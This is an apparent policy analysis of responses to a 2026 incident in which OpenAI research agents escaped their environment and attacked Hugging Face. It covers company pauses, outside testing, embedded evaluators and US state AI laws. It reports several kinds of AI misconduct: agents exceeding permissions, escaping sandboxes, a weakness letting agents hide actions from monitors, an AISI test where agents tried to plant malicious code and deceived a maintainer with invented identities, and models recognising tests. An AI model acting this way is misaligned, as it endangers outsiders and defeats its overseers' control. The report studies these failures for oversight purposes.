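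The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which led to the last pause in the table. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several unknown weaknesses. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its public safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

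At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Amodei tried to turn the individual pauses into a general policy. In his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this. The other two proposals need competitors and governments to agree.

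US authorities also began to investigate. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC had started before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted the investigation.

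### Why the companies paused

OpenAI said it paused work because of the attack and Astra's hacking ability, and the pattern of the pauses supports this explanation. OpenAI stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong and restarted them as it improved their security. It paused again in September after another escape. Anthropic likewise stopped the outside tests in which its own models had misbehaved. A company that only wanted to look cautious would have had less reason to match its pauses so closely to its failures.

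Staff pressure fits the timing less well. OpenAI halted some research runs before the letter appeared, and Altman had spoken publicly of a training pause by 29 July, the day after the letter was published. Employees of Google and Meta signed too, yet in early September Nolan (2026) counted Anthropic as only the second leading company to disclose a pause in training. The letter could still have had some effect. OpenAI's announcement of the two-week pause gives no starting date, and the largest run remained on hold for a month after the letter. Altman may have found it easier to extend a delay, or to admit to one, when his chief scientist had just called publicly for the ability to slow down, but nothing published so far shows whether he did.

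The effect of legal and commercial fear is harder to separate from that of the incident itself, because either would lead a company to react at once and fix whatever failed. OpenAI had plenty to fear. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and the US government had restricted the release of powerful models from both OpenAI and Anthropic earlier that summer. OpenAI was also trying to sell its models as a defence against hackers, which it regards as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Customers might hesitate to buy protection from a company whose own agents had just broken into somebody else's servers. The pauses were expensive, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, since a lawsuit or a government ban could have been more expensive. Internal messages from late July might show it, and the Senate or the FTC could demand them.

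Some of the slowdown would probably have come anyway. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, had reached this level. Anthropic had already begun moving employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy in April, Gizmodo reported. These earlier decisions can account for the stricter security around Astra in August, but not for the work OpenAI stopped in July.

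The incident and the fear of its consequences therefore look like the main cause, while existing policies helped determine what the companies did next. Campaigners can make only limited use of this, because they cannot responsibly cause an incident, but they can press for rules that specify in advance what a company must stop when one happens.

### Was it a policy window?

Campaigners usually hope that an incident will also prompt governments to act. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on nearly 250 interviews about US health and transport policy. He describes three mostly separate "streams": problems, which reach officials through statistics, crises and complaints; proposals, which specialists work out, often years before anyone in power wants them; and politics, meaning elections,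 the public mood and the demands of interest groups. A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change lets advocates connect a problem to a ready proposal and the political will to adopt it. Windows soon close, because attention moves on or nobody has a workable proposal.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events change policy more when an organised group is ready to use them. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for safer buildings. No equally strong group pressed for change after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief for the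 victims.

The Hugging Face attack fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The public and most officials learned of OpenAI's role at the same time, one day after the company did, so OpenAI had little time to shape the story. More than a thousand employees had signed a statement within a week, so there was also an organised group. Collecting that many signatures from rival companies is slow, so the organisers may have begun before OpenAI's admission. But the visible damage was small. Nobody died, and the attack produced no pictures like those of oiled seabirds after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska.

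Kingdon's account helps to explain what the signatories got. They had a problem to point to but no finished proposal, and their own statement says that the tools for pacing do not yet exist. Officials and companies responded mainly with measures that were easier to specify:

- The White House accord of 29 September provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It sets no limit on the pace of development.
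- The US and China agreed in September to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. This is the closest match to the international effort in the letter, but the two governments have only agreed to talk.
- OpenAI asked California to amend its SB 53 law so that developers must monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing.
- More than two dozen members of the House of Representatives formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress.
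- Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

The last two come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's bill is the most relevant to the letter, because a government that wanted to pace automated research would need to know how much was happening. In early December the bill was still a draft, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

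Politics was the other obstacle. In September President Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, which may open a second policy window, in Kingdon's terms, in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

It is too early to say that the letter failed. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, even though it had debated similar bills since the 1970s. At that pace, a law responding to OpenAI's admission would pass in December 2027. Under the two-year deadline in the first section's example, that would leave only seven months for the law to take effect and do any good.

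Neither theory makes sharp predictions, so this case can give only limited support to either. Whether or not Congress passes a law in 2027, an analyst can explain the result by saying that the window was open or that it had closed. Birkland's point about organised groups is more useful to a donor, because it implies that preparation has to happen before an incident. For example, a detailed method for verifying a slowdown would have helped more on 28 July than another thousand signatures.

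### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI company staff had tried a public letter before, with much less support from their employers. On 4 June 2024, 13 people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. One of the 13 was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project.

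They called on the companies to stop using contracts to forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report dangers to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to allow open criticism that reveals no trade secrets. They also demanded that companies not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. The New York Post (2024) quoted OpenAI's reply that it was proud of its safety record.

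OpenAI had partly met the demand about contracts before the letter appeared. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not take the shares and released most former employees from the promise. The credit belongs to the people who resigned and talked to journalists. Some of those former employees later signed the letter. In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index found no other company that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

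California's SB 53 went further by forbidding developers of the most advanced models, since January 2026, to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Contracts cannot take this protection away. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who reported a problem what they are doing about it. But the law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report inside the company or to the authorities. It does not protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more workers.

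SB 53 took effect 19 months after the letter. The signatories can claim only part of the credit, because California's lawmakers had already been working on whistleblower protection in SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Still, the letter's demands were specific enough to write into a statute, and SB 53 made some of them legally binding on companies, which a voluntary promise would not have done. The 2026 letter had almost a hundred times as many signatories and management's approval, but it contained much less that lawmakers could write into a statute.

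Both letters depended on employees willing to take a risk, and almost a quarter of the original signatories in 2026 still withheld their names. Whistleblower protection is inexpensive and may encourage more employees to speak. But it might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has not suggested that the team that noticed the agents' messages in May was afraid to report them. The people who could have acted on the information did not grasp its importance. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern and who may stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity.

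## Testing by governments and independent bodies

OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' forbidden messages in May 2026 but did not see how serious they were. Outside testers might have recognized the danger, since they have no product to release and have often examined other companies' models. They give a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a simulated network, or attack its safeguards to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Outside testing needs no new law, but it needs the company's cooperation unless a government can demand access.

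### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, the first state body for testing AI, in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and directed it more towards crime and national security. AISI, which is part of the science department, tests leading models before release, advises officials and has over £15 million for research grants. By 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff.

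The government's 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so this comes to between £60 million and £80 million a year.

No British law requires developers to give AISI access to their models. Companies do so under voluntary agreements, which give AISI more access than customers get. It can test models before their public release. To measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, it can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

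Some outside testing would have happened without AISI. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, which came out eight months before the Bletchley summit. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had given early versions of its o3 model to several private testers and to the British and American institutes. The main thing a government adds is probably secret knowledge about threats. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI works with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

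### From finding to fix

The first model that the UK and US institutes tested together before release was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published their results in November 2024, about four weeks after the model came out. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* summarises them. The model did worse than human experts on biology questions, but sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software. It completed 90 percent of the hacking tasks for non-experts and 36 percent of those at apprentice level. Jailbreaks defeated its safeguards, as they had those of other models. The testing agreements were voluntary, so no result could have obliged Anthropic to delay the release.

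A test in July 2025 had a clearer effect. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI found. CAISI's experts first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents in an attack that worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on other websites.

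OpenAI says the collaboration led to quick repairs. The centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version, so the flaws had presumably already reached customers. OpenAI also credits joint red-teaming with government testers for stronger safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI has an interest in making the partnership look good, but a company is unlikely to invent a serious flaw in its own product. We can't tell whether OpenAI's staff would have found the flaws without the centre's help, or whether a criminal would have found them first.

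The two tests had different consequences partly because they found different things. A security hole has a specific fix that costs little and improves the product. If testers find that a model is too good at hacking, the remedy may be to delay or restrict it, which a company has far more reason to resist.

### The hacking tests of 2026

Much of AISI's work now concerns hacking. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. The agent's score depends on how much computing the tester pays for. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute warned that cheaper tests may understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An attacker with a larger budget than the tester might succeed with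 a model that failed the test.

Later that month one of these tests went wrong. AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win over its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

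Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), as Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) also reports. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' filters. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going outside the permitted area. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

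The institute's supervision was also poor. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July only because general security software flagged unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

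This may be the institute's most important finding so far, and it came from an accident in a test of something else. It gave companies and officials evidence from a government body that an agent could try to deceive real people without being told to. It also led Anthropic, whose models had misbehaved in other outside tests too, to suspend outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks.

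### Who can demand a change

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and, like AISI, began as an AI Safety Institute. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and it cannot order a company to change a model. The US government as a whole has more leverage, and in the summer of 2026 it restricted the release of powerful models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The European Commission has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and require access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its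 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The developer, by agreement | The institute, and the developer in its own reports | Nobody under the agreement |
| US CAISI | The developer, by agreement | The centre, and the developer in its own reports | Nobody under the agreement |
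| European Commission | The law | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The Commission |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Nobody |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Mostly the assessors, on terms that vary | Nobody |

The Commission's powers look by far the strongest on paper, but they were only four months old in early December, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, warns in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that US political pressure could weaken enforcement. If the Commission were afraid to use its powers, they would achieve little more than a voluntary agreement, though developers may still behave better because they cannot be sure that it won't use them.

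### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a good test before release comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a test of the finished product would have missed it. This example supports Apollo Research's argument, though the organization had something to gain from making it, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff.

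Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such evaluators in September 2026. Before signing any terms, each company sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The companies feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

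Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access to the company. NDTV reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic may remove narrowly defined information from their reports but cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction.

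Other evaluators at Anthropic have less independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

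OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will test its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
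- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months, so its work would last until about March 2027. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

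In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall short of what Sam Altman promised. He likes the choice of assessors and that OpenAI accepted them voluntarily, but he thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessment team and choose which employees they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI will select the staff Apollo speaks to.

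That restriction matters more because OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who saw their colleagues dismissed may tell evaluators less.

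### What access produced at Anthropic

A METR study from the same autumn is an example of what inside access can achieve. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI doing the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the study as separate from the embedded programme.

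Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a METR study that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

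At twice the old rate, Anthropic would make two years of progress in one, the pace named in the new threshold of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only public data could hardly have challenged Anthropic on this point.

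METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR worries about. This is a reasonable defence, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement and honesty. It helps that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it does accept free use of the companies' models.

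McCandlish promised a report from Anthropic on the same question and new safety measures in the following weeks. On 30 November the company paused its general release of new advanced models. The timing suggests that METR influenced the decision but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic was already under pressure from several directions.

### Too few auditors

Brundage argues that there are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies rigorously for every kind of risk, so someone must choose between covering many companies superficially and a few in depth. He would focus on the top few dozen companies at most, and on a narrow set of the worst risks. He accepts that the 70th most capable company may soon be dangerous too, but doubts there will be enough auditors even to make sure the 7th has its biggest risks under control.

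As a rough estimate, putting a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, in each of the 12 companies with a safety framework would take 72 people. Covering 36 companies would take 216, and 300 companies would take 1,800. Six may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If he is right, even Brundage's short list is too long for the available auditors to cover.

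The same few organisations are already involved in almost all outside checks. METR works inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI, is due to review AISI's accident and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. A mistake in METR's methods could therefore affect several supposedly independent checks at once.

AI tools may eventually relieve the shortage, but Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had six days on site, found their AI assistants' analysis often wrong or overconfident. Consulting firms such as Accenture could provide staff much sooner, but they would bring the commercial ties that other evaluators object to. Brundage thinks legal requirements passed in 2025 would have created demand and enlarged the profession. Illinois now requires audits, and other states are considering a requirement. But demand could also grow faster than the supply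 of auditors, and companies would then have to hire whoever was available.

There is no agreed standard for such an audit either. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said lawmakers must first define what an audit measures (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, was more concerned about companies that choose and pay their own auditors. Donors can help with both problems by paying for auditors' training and work on standards, neither of which requires a company's permission.

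### When nobody has to listen, and when the model notices

A test finding has force only when someone else, such as a regulator, a court or a customer, can act on it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic did not have to withdraw the report or hold back a model. California, by contrast, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and what its attorney general described as dozens of other incidents in which the company lost control, ITPro reports.

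The test may also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test tends to follow its rules more strictly. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model showed signs of recognising an artificial situation in about 13 percent of automated scenarios, according to the Greek news site LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* ("I think you're testing me"). The true share could be higher, because a model might notice without showing it.

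Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. AISI does not know to what extent the agent in its July test believed that the people it was deceiving were fictional. If the agent believed the whole situation was fictional, the result exaggerates its willingness to deceive real people, although the messages it sent were real.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but AISI's attempt to do so with an open internet connection exposed strangers to an attack. Embedded evaluators can instead read records of what models did during ordinary work inside the company. Apollo intends to do this at OpenAI to check whether models have tried to undermine their developers. A model has less reason to suspect a test during real work, but the records only cover situations that have already occurred, and OpenAI decides which records Apollo may see.

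## State laws on frontier AI

Outside testers can tell an AI company that its model is dangerous, but in most of the US no law requires the company to act. Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law, so campaigners have turned to the states. They began in California in 2024 with an ambitious bill that failed. California, New York and Illinois have since passed more modest laws, and Congress is considering whether to override them.

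### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco who won a seat in Congress this November, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the news site Mission Local, the bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire an outside auditor every year, and maintain a "kill switch" to shut a model down. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill. Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical".

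The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his reason, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, and their work became the basis of Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so his stated objection cannot fully explain the veto. The more important difference between the bills is that SB 53 does not require audits or a kill switch.

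Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress's complaint that companies would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of dealing with demonstrable harm. Anthropic supported the bill in its final stages, and OpenAI and Meta reacted mildly after Newsom signed it, as Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*.

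By then lobbyists had won further cuts. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. Late amendments also gave whistleblower protection to fewer employees, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. A campaigner who started in February 2024 with the two-year deadline from the first section's example would have seen the law take effect about a month before that deadline.

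### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework, and review it at least once a year.
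- Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
- All frontier developers must publish transparency reports on their models.
- All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

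The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Members of the public cannot sue over a missing framework or report, but employees can sue a company that punishes them for using the whistleblower provisions. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so a single fine would deter a company much less than the bad publicity would.

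### New York, Illinois and California's second round

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who later ran unsuccessfully for Congress, introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Lawmakers had planned fines of up to $30 million, but the final law allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California does. Developers had to register from November 2026, WXXI News reported. That first requirement came about 20 months after Bores introduced the bill, and the rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

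Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Like the other two states, it now has rules on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It also requires the outside audits that California had dropped.

California returned to AI auditing the same year with two laws. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

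| Bill | Outcome | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Risk assessments, annual outside audits, kill switch |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Mostly in force from 1 January 2027 | Detailed safety policies, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, outside audits |
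| California SB 813 | Signed in 2026 | Framework for independent safety assessors |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | Register of auditors, standards for their independence |

SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the supply and quality of auditors. A general duty to hire one is still only a proposal in California. On 18 November a panel of four experts, which Newsom had convened, recommended this and several other changes. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives the details:

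- Independent auditors would have to test AI models. The state would license the auditors, and might choose which one examines which company.
- Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and more kinds of incident would count.
- The state could order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing they spend on automating their research.
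- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

Having the state assign auditors is meant to address a problem that auditors admit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them.

Newsom, who leaves office in January, said on 23 November that his staff had drafted a bill and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature returns on 7 December. If it passes the bill, California will adopt the audits and the kill switch about 27 months after Newsom vetoed them.

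### What the laws have changed so far

SB 53 has probably had little effect on whether companies publish safety frameworks, because the leading developers had already published theirs voluntarily. But under the law, a large developer now risks a fine if it withdraws its framework altogether or makes materially false statements about complying with it. Companies can still weaken their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

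The incident reports were supposed to give the state information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. The first big test was the Hugging Face attack, but on 10 August Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. As KQED explains, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee puts catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

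Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027, but it may not show whether developers are complying, because it will be anonymized and combine all the reports.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, relying on older laws. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, obstructed the state's investigation, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that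 the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found.

No court has ruled on these claims yet. If the figure of 80 is right, the state learned it from the attorney general's investigation, because the reporting rule leaves out most accidents during testing and would not have revealed it. California could have investigated and sued without SB 53, so campaigners for SB 53 should not count the lawsuit among its effects.

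### Would the vetoed bill have done better?

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee told the site that the bill would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years". That estimate fits the timing, since compulsory audits came back as an official recommendation 26 months after the veto.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Only two months passed between the agents' first forbidden message and the break-in, so an annual audit could easily have missed the warning signs. A kill switch helps only if someone sees the need to use it, and OpenAI's managers did not. But an auditor might have noticed a more lasting weakness, that OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests.

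A legal duty would also have changed what investigators could ask afterwards. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored both of Wiener's bills, praised their report but said it barely covered OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

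### Are weak first laws worth passing?

Brundage argues that lobbyists weakened California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act so much that a company with a terrible safety policy can still comply. California only requires the company to publish its policy. New York will require the policy to be detailed, but Brundage says "it can be detailed garbage". He adds that nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows the policy.

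The text of SB 53 largely supports Brundage's argument. A large developer must explain how it assesses risk thresholds and applies safeguards, but the law sets no minimum standard for either. SaferAI gave one company's framework a score of 8 percent, and nothing in SB 53 would clearly force that company to improve it. But Brundage leaves out the law's penalty for false statements, which makes it risky for a company to publish an excellent policy and lie about following it. His point about outside checks is also less true now that Illinois requires audits.

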